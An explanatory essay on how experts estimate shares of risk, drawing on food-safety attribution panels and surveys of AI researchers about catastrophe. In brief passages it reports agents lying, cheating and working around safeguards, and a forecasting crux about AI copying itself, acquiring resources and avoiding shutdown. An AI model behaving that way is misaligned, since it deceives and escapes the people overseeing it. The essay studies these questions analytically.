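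When two climate researchers recommended a single set of best-estimate probabilities for future emissions, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) made the same objection in *Climate change*. They warned that such probabilities could give decision-makers "a false sense of certainty" and lead to costly adjustments later.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and others at RAND, an American research organisation, developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts start with the available policies and look for the conditions under which each would fail. They aim to find a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

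Take an invented food agency that can afford one of three programmes. It first sets a goal, which is to prevent at least 40,000 illnesses a year, and lists the programmes and the rival expert views. It then calculates how each programme would do if each expert were right:

| Illnesses prevented per year | Expert A: mostly poultry | Expert B: mostly produce | Expert C: many foods equally |
|---|---|---|---|
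| Inspect poultry plants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Inspect produce farms | 15,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Train kitchen staff | 50,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

Next, the agency checks which options could miss the goal. Poultry inspection misses it unless A is right, and produce inspection misses it unless B is right. Training meets the goal in every column. The agency can then try to improve on training. For example, it could start with training and agree in advance to switch to poultry inspection if genetic tests trace most infections to poultry.

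The agency uses probabilities only at the end, to ask what it would have to believe to choose differently. If B and C are equally likely to be right, training prevents more illness on average than poultry inspection unless A has more than a 40% chance of being right. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 35% can therefore both approve training without settling their disagreement. Lempert's *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* recommends this order of work: start from a wide range of views, find out which of them change the ranking of the options, and seek agreement on actions that perform well across them.

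Real applications use computers to generate far more futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together under 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. Adding subsidies to the tax could help if energy users had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper as more of them adopted it or they could learn about it by using it.

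A robust policy can be ambitious. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the method to rival models of the climate and the economy, without giving each model a probability, and the result supports cutting emissions faster.

### Where the weights come back

Training ranked first in the table partly because of the goal. If the agency had to prevent 60,000 illnesses, training would miss the goal in every column, while poultry and produce inspection would each meet it in one. Someone has to choose the goal, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's developers on how large a shortfall from the best option still counts as small.

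The agency also has to decide how to count the columns, because a simple count gives each one the same weight. With the goal at 60,000, the two inspection programmes are tied. If the analyst then splits A's view into two versions, one in which fresh chicken is to blame and one in which frozen chicken is, poultry inspection passes in two columns and produce inspection in one. Poultry inspection now looks more robust, although nobody has learned anything new about salmonella.

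Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a measure of robustness implicitly introduces probabilities in this way. They suggest that analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures could reply that, if the evidence doesn't make any one distribution correct, the fraction of distributions under which a policy does well isn't the probability that it will do well. They find the objection harder to avoid when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

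Robust decision making still relies on subjective judgment, and Lempert and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Analysts choose the models, the ranges of the inputs and the policies to compare, and a critic should ask what they left out. Lempert and colleagues also accept that ordinary prediction is probably more useful where science can set firm bounds on a problem, or where there are few opportunities to hedge. The method also has its own track-record problem because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, analysts developed it recently for policies with very long-run effects, and nobody has yet seen how those policies turn out.

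What remains of the method still seems valuable to me. In the example, the agency only needs to know whether A's chance of being right is above or below 40%, which is much easier to agree on than a precise figure.

### Numbers that nobody writes down

Defenders of estimates reply that a decision still depends on a number when nobody states it. Regulations imply estimates just as budgets do. Suppose a rule would cost 10 billion dollars a year and cut the yearly chance of a 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if that chance is above 1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy.

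The reply is weaker than it looks in the case of restrictions. A jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because the law requires strong evidence to convict. A government could likewise refuse to restrict AI without strong evidence, whatever its officials privately believe. But a safety budget has no such default, because officials have to allocate the money to something.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a fair question, since a policy could easily do some good if the risk is negligible but achieve almost nothing if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They may be right, but this is a judgment about how likely a catastrophe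 is with and without the restrictions, and the lack of reference classes makes such judgments hard for everyone.

In food safety, researchers can check some expert shares. The American experts who blamed poultry for most campylobacter infections contradicted the outbreak records, but genetic evidence later supported them. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest where nobody can observe the outcomes, and it doesn't rule out asking experts in general. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that modellers can compare flood predictions with flood records, whereas the AI catastrophes that concern them haven't happened. Waiting for such events to test the models would defeat the models' purpose. Participants in their workshop suggested testing parts of a model instead, and checking whether its conclusions hold when uncertain inputs change.

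### How long policy should wait

Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she grants much of their case. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because looser rules would be easier to abuse. She suspects that policymakers who relied less on established science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

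She disagrees with them about the risk itself and about how much harm waiting could do. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and by her estimate a scientific consensus took about eighty years to emerge. She thinks norms that slow have a serious chance of getting people killed in the case of AI. She illustrates the problem with a randomised trial by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The trial found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers left the study or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

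Cotra still doesn't propose abandoning the standards. She expects the evidence to remain much weaker than the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but thinks researchers could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time. Researchers used to debate whether people would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and those questions now have answers. Thousands of public examples also show agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

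Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in 2024 that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about AI catastrophe. Newer evidence shows that some steps in the feared scenarios can happen, and it supports some scenarios more than others. It doesn't give a probability of extinction, but it could change how experts divide the risk among scenarios, even if their estimates of the total risk stay far apart.

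### Whether a share can be better known than the total

Several of the objections apply to the total probability of catastrophe but barely apply to shares of the risk. A share of 30% is large enough to avoid the objection that scoring rules can't test tiny probabilities. Nobody multiplies a share by an almost infinite loss to justify drastic measures, and dividing an existing safety budget doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

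Experts can also know a share more precisely than the total when the main uncertainty affects every scenario equally. Suppose two scenarios both require AI that far surpasses people, and experts put the chance of such AI by 2100 anywhere from 10% to 90%. They agree that, if it arrives, one scenario has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other a 1% chance. The total risk then ranges from 0.3% to 2.7%, but the first scenario's share is always two-thirds. A bias that inflated every estimate by the same factor would also leave the shares unchanged. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that risk models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the interventions in the same order.

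But if the uncertainty concerns one scenario, estimates of its share of the risk are no more reliable than estimates of the total. If one scenario has a 1% chance and experts' estimates for the other range from 0.1% to 10%, the second scenario's share could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. In food safety, the total can easily be better known than the shares, since a health agency can count salmonella patients without knowing what they ate.

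The available numbers for AI make shares look better known than they probably are. In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the answers gave the first scenario between 5% and 20% of the risk, a fourfold range. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the answers for the total probability of extinction covered a 48-fold range. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the two groups answered questions about different outcomes, and six shares that have to add up to 100% can't all be very large or very small. Even real agreement on the shares wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the shares of a catastrophe that hasn't happened have no reference class either.

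Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that applies to estimates of risk shares as much as to estimates of total risk. If humanity were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. With AI, it is unclear what development without safety work would look like, because companies make their systems more controllable to sell them. Experts therefore have to guess how much safety work to assume. If they include current work, a scenario's share may be small only because that work is succeeding. A funder who followed the shares could then cut the work's funding, as the ministry did when it moved money away from its water pipes.

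## Why experts disagree

Two experts who agree on every fact can still give an AI scenario different risk shares if one assumes that today's safety work continues and the other assumes that it stops. A question that specified which assumption to use would bring their estimates together, but studying the scenario would not. Funders would therefore do well to find out why estimates differ before averaging them, dividing money between camps or paying for research.

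### Five sources of spread

Suppose a panel's estimates of poultry's share of salmonella cases range from 30% to 70%. The experts could disagree for at least five reasons, which call for different responses from a food agency.

| Source of spread | How it could arise here | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Some experts have seen genetic tests, others only outbreak records | Share the evidence, and consider a study if the gap remains |
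| Different readings of the question | Some count a salad that touched raw chicken as poultry | Reword the question and ask again |
| Different values | Some give more weight to deaths, others to the number of people who fall ill | Ask about each harm separately, then choose the weights openly |
| Who was sampled | The invitation list included many poultry inspectors | Report each group's answers separately, or reweight them |
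| Random noise | An expert who says 60% today would have said 50% last week | Ask more experts, or ask the same ones again |

Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different assumptions about how the world works. The table lists this under differences in evidence, but sharing data reduces it less than it reduces the others.

Sampling determines which opinions end up in the results, though it doesn't cause those opinions. If poultry inspectors put the share at 60% on average and epidemiologists put it at 20%, a panel with three inspectors for every epidemiologist has a mean of 50%. With the proportions reversed, the mean is 30%. An agency that funds risks in proportion to their shares would move a fifth of its salmonella budget depending on which panel it used, and inviting more people from the same list wouldn't correct the error.

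Values should matter only when experts estimate shares of harm rather than shares of cases.

Researchers can't tell from the estimates alone which of these sources is causing experts to disagree. They need to build a test into the survey, and most surveys can test for only one or two sources.

### Wording and the AI Impacts survey

Researchers can detect the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, does this in its survey of AI researchers, which it has run four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

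According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, a survey team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

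The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because many people answer in round numbers, a median can jump this much when fairly few of them change their answers.

Wording had a much larger effect on the survey's forecasts of when AI will match people. When asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042. When asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation fully, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap, though differences in definition and phrasing probably contribute.

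The extinction questions show a smaller inconsistency. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for both the general question and a version limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for a version that asked only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Every such catastrophe is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the general one. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably made a catastrophe easier to believe by giving people a concrete story to think about.

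The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, which replies to the survey's critics, discusses an experiment from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The experimenters gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the usual format.

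AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny, because a person who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It also knows of no other study that found this effect. Both points are fair, but they don't show which format comes closer to what people believe.

Sometimes the analysts misread the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what percentage of its members would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. In its report, the institute at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain both that 23% of the panel would choose that description and that those members would be wrong. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the mistake.

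Experts can also appear to disagree because they are using different thresholds for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel put most AI risks above 10%, while forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. In the Delphi study, a million deaths qualified as a catastrophe, whereas one of the tournaments required 800 million.

When experts' estimates differ because they interpreted the question differently, a funder has no reason to hedge against the spread or pay for research into it. Rewording the question and sending it out again takes little effort, and until someone does, the average mixes answers to different questions.

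### Who chooses to answer

When nine out of ten people ignore a survey, those who worry most may be overrepresented among those who reply. In the 2023 round, about 40% of respondents put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about that round, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the true share would be about 20% if such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else.

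If 182 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 30% of the worried ones and 10% of the others reply to a survey, about 55 replies come from worried researchers and 82 from the others, so worried researchers make up 40% of respondents. The same bias in the 2024 round would mean that 26% of researchers, rather than 51%, put the risk at 10% or more, and the true median would be below 10%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing and backers of the survey's 2023 round. It linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat, and argued that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes that view. Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

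AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few sceptics could have quit in protest. Half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. AI Impacts says of the backers that money for such work was easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents $50 each so that more people would reply.

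AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so people with a professional interest in AI risk can't account for the 5%.

This largely rebuts the claim that activists produced the result. A milder bias is still possible, because someone who has never studied AI risk can still feel uneasy about it and be more willing to fill in a survey. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found biases in both directions. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degrees in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher risk estimates. In the 2024 round, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish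 less at the venues from which the names were drawn.

Who is surveyed can matter far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most. However, the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the audience.

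The AI Delphi study is more exposed to this problem than the AI Impacts survey. Its organisers recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be unusually concerned. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

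The Delphi study is more informative about what experts disagree on. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran its three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and read the reasons behind them.

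Saeri and colleagues found the widest disagreement in the tails, meaning the most extreme outcomes. For most risks, the experts' average severity was close to "substantial", a level that covers 1 to 99 casualties or losses of 1 million to 100 million dollars. They differed sharply over how many points to give to "catastrophic". In this invented example, two experts have the same average:

| Level of harm (score) | First expert | Second expert |
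|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | 2% | 20% |
| Minor (2) | 22% | 20% |
| Substantial (3) | 52% | 25% |
| Severe (4) | 22% | 10% |
| Catastrophic (5) | 2% | 25% |
| **Average score** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

If a catastrophe kills at least a million people, the catastrophe level alone adds at least 20,000 expected deaths to the first expert's forecast and at least 250,000 to the second's. A funder who saw only their average scores would think the two experts agreed.

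Experts disagreed more about risks without historical records, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals, than about risks like cybercrime, which suggests that missing evidence is part of the explanation. The "catastrophic" level also covered very different outcomes, including both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule. Experts who pictured different outcomes, or who judged one to be much worse than the other, could give different estimates even if they agreed on the facts. The categories were similarly open to interpretation. For example, "weapons and cyberattacks" included both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal using a chatbot.

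Saeri and colleagues also asked which groups are most vulnerable to each risk and which are most responsible for dealing with it. They consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better data could show who is exposed, and disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, more data wouldn't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm done by its customers' AI systems, because that depends on how much blame belongs to distant causes.

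A funder could reasonably pay for a study of who is exposed, but settling who should pay for protection would take a political decision or a negotiation. However, the classification is the researchers' own interpretation. To test it, they would have to show the experts new evidence and see which answers changed.

Experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required more than 60% of the experts to choose the median rating. At least half of the experts must choose the top rating for it to be the median, but a middle rating can be the median with fewer.

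One question asked every expert to pick, from all 24 risks, the three that worried them most as causes of harm over the next five years. Only 26.8% picked the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% picked power centralisation and 22.1% picked disinformation. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so the top risk got only about twice as many votes as expected by chance. A budget in proportion to these votes would give the top risk about 9% of the money, compared with 4% under an even split.

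Every expert considered the same list, so these differences can't come from experts rating different risks. They could easily come from values, since each expert had to decide how to weigh a likely harm against a worse but less likely one. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by estimated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially vivid or care about harms that the severity scale left out.

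Surveys of AI researchers show a similar difference between concern and probability. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because someone can think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control of the future and still worry more, day to day, about deepfakes.

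### What happens when experts share their evidence

One possible reason experts disagree is that they know different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about their beliefs and how well they knew certain technical terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Many knew little about AI safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or knew it only by name. Sixty-three percent were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

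Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. The table shows average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
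| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field concludes that anyone explaining AI safety should start with the basic concepts, which assumes that unfamiliarity causes at least some of the scepticism. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side may lack evidence that the other has.

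The safety researchers' averages come from ten people at most, and most of those had taken part in the same fellowship. Only 10% of the experts Field contacted replied. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is a reason to doubt that lack of familiarity explains most of the spread, although the two surveys measured different things and a shared median can hide differences among people with higher or lower estimates.

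An experiment can test this more directly by having experts exchange evidence. After months of such exchanges in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still about eight times the superforecasters'. However, the tournament covered many subjects besides AI, so participants may not have examined each other's arguments on AI closely.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

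Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that would be resolved by 2030, and estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their view of the risk. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. A funder who paid for that answer should therefore expect about 95% of the gap to remain.

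The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original dispute was therefore about how soon disaster could come and what form it would take. The researchers also concluded that the groups held fundamentally different worldviews, for example about how quickly the world can change. Such assumptions affect how people interpret new evidence, which would explain why exchanging evidence did so little to resolve the dispute.

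Recent forecasts fit this explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. If superforecasters had seen less danger in AI only because they expected slower progress, we would expect their date to be later than the experts'. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers one benchmark and the forecasters weren't all the same people as in 2022.

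Language models are an extreme case of shared evidence, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. The models' training data probably included published surveys of those researchers, and developers' training choices may also have affected the answers. A funder who replaced a human panel with these models would get a consensus that looked strong but contained very little independent evidence.

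### Random noise

None of these studies shows how much human experts' answers vary by chance. Measuring this would require asking the same people the same question twice, after they had forgotten their first answers but before they had learned anything new. The Delphi study asked three times, but it showed experts their earlier answers along with everyone else's. Experts who changed their answers may have been persuaded or wanted to fit in, and those who didn't may simply have left their earlier answers alone.

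If the noise in an expert's two answers is independent and equally large, a simple formula gives its size:

**noise = standard deviation of the changes between the two answers ÷ √2**

Suppose a panel's estimates of a risk share have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the changes in those estimates between the two rounds have a standard deviation of 14. The noise in each round is then 14/√2, or about 10 points. Because variances add, the standard deviation of the experts' underlying beliefs is √(20² − 10²), or about 17 points.

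The value of settling a disputed share is roughly proportional to the square of the spread of expert estimates. Removing the noise from that spread reduces the value of a study by a quarter, so an agency that would have spent up to 8% of its budget on one should spend no more than about 6%.

Noise matters less for the average than for a single answer, because the experts' errors partly cancel out. Noise of 10 points in each answer adds only 2 points of error to the mean of 25 experts, but 5 points to the mean of four, the size of many of the WHO's food safety panels.

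## How categories and averaging rules change the shares

An expert might give poultry a different share if the worksheet grouped the foods differently, even if the expert's answers never varied by chance. Organisers choose the list of causes before the experts answer, and analysts choose how to average the answers afterwards. Either choice can change a share by tens of percentage points, even when no one has learned anything new about the risk.

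### Causes left off the list

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a classic 1978 experiment about cars that won't start. Students saw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. One group saw six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

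| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not listed |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not listed |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | not listed |
| Starting system | 20% | not listed | 36% |
| Ignition | 14% | not listed | 34% |
| Mischief | 5% | not listed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree should have given "other" about 47%, because it now also covered the starting system, ignition and mischief. They gave it 14%, and most of the missing share went to the branches they could see. On the second pruned tree, "other" should have been 61% but was 23%.

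Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics' figures look somewhat better than that. They put 22% in "other" when it should have been 44%, so they moved about 40% of the missing share there, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But there were only 29 mechanics in all, and they still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

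The list can also affect the total. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. The original paper, *Fault trees*, reports that showing one branch as two made people think it more important, whereas adding detail within the branches had little effect.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate "other." People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Trusting the tree is fairly sensible, and experts might trust a worksheet from a public health agency in the same way.

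### Unpacking a cause into its parts

Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a broad category in a question with its parts. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that an American's death was from natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Tversky and Koehler explain such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability of A rather than B is then:

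**probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)**

People usually assign a lower probability to a broad category than they assign to its parts in total, because naming the parts reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook or take less seriously.

Suppose four causes each have a support of 10 when listed separately, so each gets a 25% share. If the organiser merges the last two and the merged category has a support of 14, their combined share falls from 50% to 41%, and the other two causes' shares rise to 29% each.

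When people judge causes one at a time, their answers can add up to more than 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people that a student was studying one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course. The participants separately judged how likely each subject was. Only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, because such a course seemed to support all four subjects.

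News of a more capable AI system could similarly make several catastrophe scenarios seem more likely at once. If a survey asks for shares, the total can't exceed 100%, but the scenarios it lists separately can still gain share from those it groups together.

The unpacking effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. This helps more in food safety, where experts can think about how many of 100 patients ate poultry, than with a catastrophe that can happen only once. Estimating frequencies doesn't eliminate the effect, since participants in the fault-tree experiment estimated frequencies too.

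### The pull towards an even split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that neither forgotten causes nor ambiguous categories fully explain these results. They think people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The answers therefore depend on how the organiser divides the possibilities, an effect they call partition dependence.

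A simple formula captures the idea:

**stated share = w × believed share + (1 − w) ÷ number of options**

Here *w* is the weight an expert gives to his or her own belief. If *w* is 0.7 and the expert believes a cause accounts for 10% of the risk, the stated share on a list of four options is 14.5% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25%). If the organiser splits that cause into two equal parts, making five options, each part gets 9.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%), or 19% together.

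Fox and Clemen found this pull in five studies covering separate events and numerical quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, give figures from earlier experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich. One version of a question asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. Another version asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. On questions like these, 49% of people who saw the second kind of wording gave exactly the even-split answer, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those who saw the first kind. In another experiment, people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter and estimated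 the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the results, though the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect in one of the original questions or in an experiment where people chose between bets. The evidence that wording changes the numbers people write down is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their choices. Wording can still affect a budget if a funder bases it directly on the written numbers.

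*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a reason why the number of options listed affects experts less when they know more. In this model, people combine the examples they recall with a starting assumption that every option is equally likely. Suppose the assumption counts as one example per option, and half of the examples an expert recalls point to cause A. An expert who recalls six examples would give A 50% (4 ÷ 8) with two options but only 33% (4 ÷ 12) with six. An expert who recalls 60 examples would give A 50% with two options and 47% with six.

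### Short and long lists of foods

The WHO's earlier elicitation shows how hard it is to tell whether a list is complete. It included "other food" so that experts could point out missing foods (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*). The combined estimate for "other food" was 0% in 116 of 154 pairings of disease and subregion, and never more than 5%. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues took this as a sign that the experts generally agreed with the list. But the fault-tree experiment suggests that the estimates for "other food" would have stayed small even if important foods had been missing.

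They suspected that the lists for two parasites, *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia*, were too short, because the ranges for "other food" were wider. The *Cryptosporidium* list had only dairy, vegetables, and fruit and nuts. The earlier American survey had offered 11 kinds of food, and its experts attributed 35% of cases to foods that the WHO left off. In the subregion that includes the United States, the WHO's panel attributed less than 2% to "other food". Fruit and vegetables accounted for 60% in the American survey and 91% in the WHO's.

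The two panels also had different members and were asked to attribute cases at different points along the food chain, so the lists don't explain the whole gap. The longer list wasn't necessarily better, either. An analysis of American outbreaks attributed every *Cryptosporidium* case to produce, which suggests that the longer list may have led experts to assign shares to foods that cause few cases.

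A pull towards an even split may also have affected a Dutch study from 2008. In *Attribution of Foodborne Pathogens Using Structured Expert Elicitation*, Havelaar, Vargas Galindo and colleagues had experts divide the cases of 17 diseases among five routes: food, the environment, other people, animals and foreign travel. The experts gave small shares to several routes that make no biological sense. For example, they attributed 1% of *Toxoplasma* cases to direct infection by other people, although humans don't excrete the parasite in an infectious form. Havelaar and colleagues reanalysed the data in other ways and concluded that these shares reflected what the experts believed. A pull towards an even split would also produce them, because it gives every listed option some share.

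The same pull toward an even split would reduce the share of a dominant cause. The Dutch experts attributed 55% of salmonella cases to food, whereas five other national estimates put food's share at 87% or more. With five routes, an even split gives food 20%. An expert who believed the share was 90% would have to move halfway to 20% to answer 55%, which seems a lot for a specialist. Part of the gap probably comes from the separate travel category, which received 14% and would include people who ate contaminated food abroad.

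### Remedies

Choosing better-informed experts helps, as Fox and Clemen's results show, but it doesn't solve the problem. Organisers can also remove impossible options before sending out the worksheet, as the WHO's task forces tried to do for the 2026 study. This prevents an even split from giving those options a share, but it doesn't help with unlikely causes that have to stay on the list.

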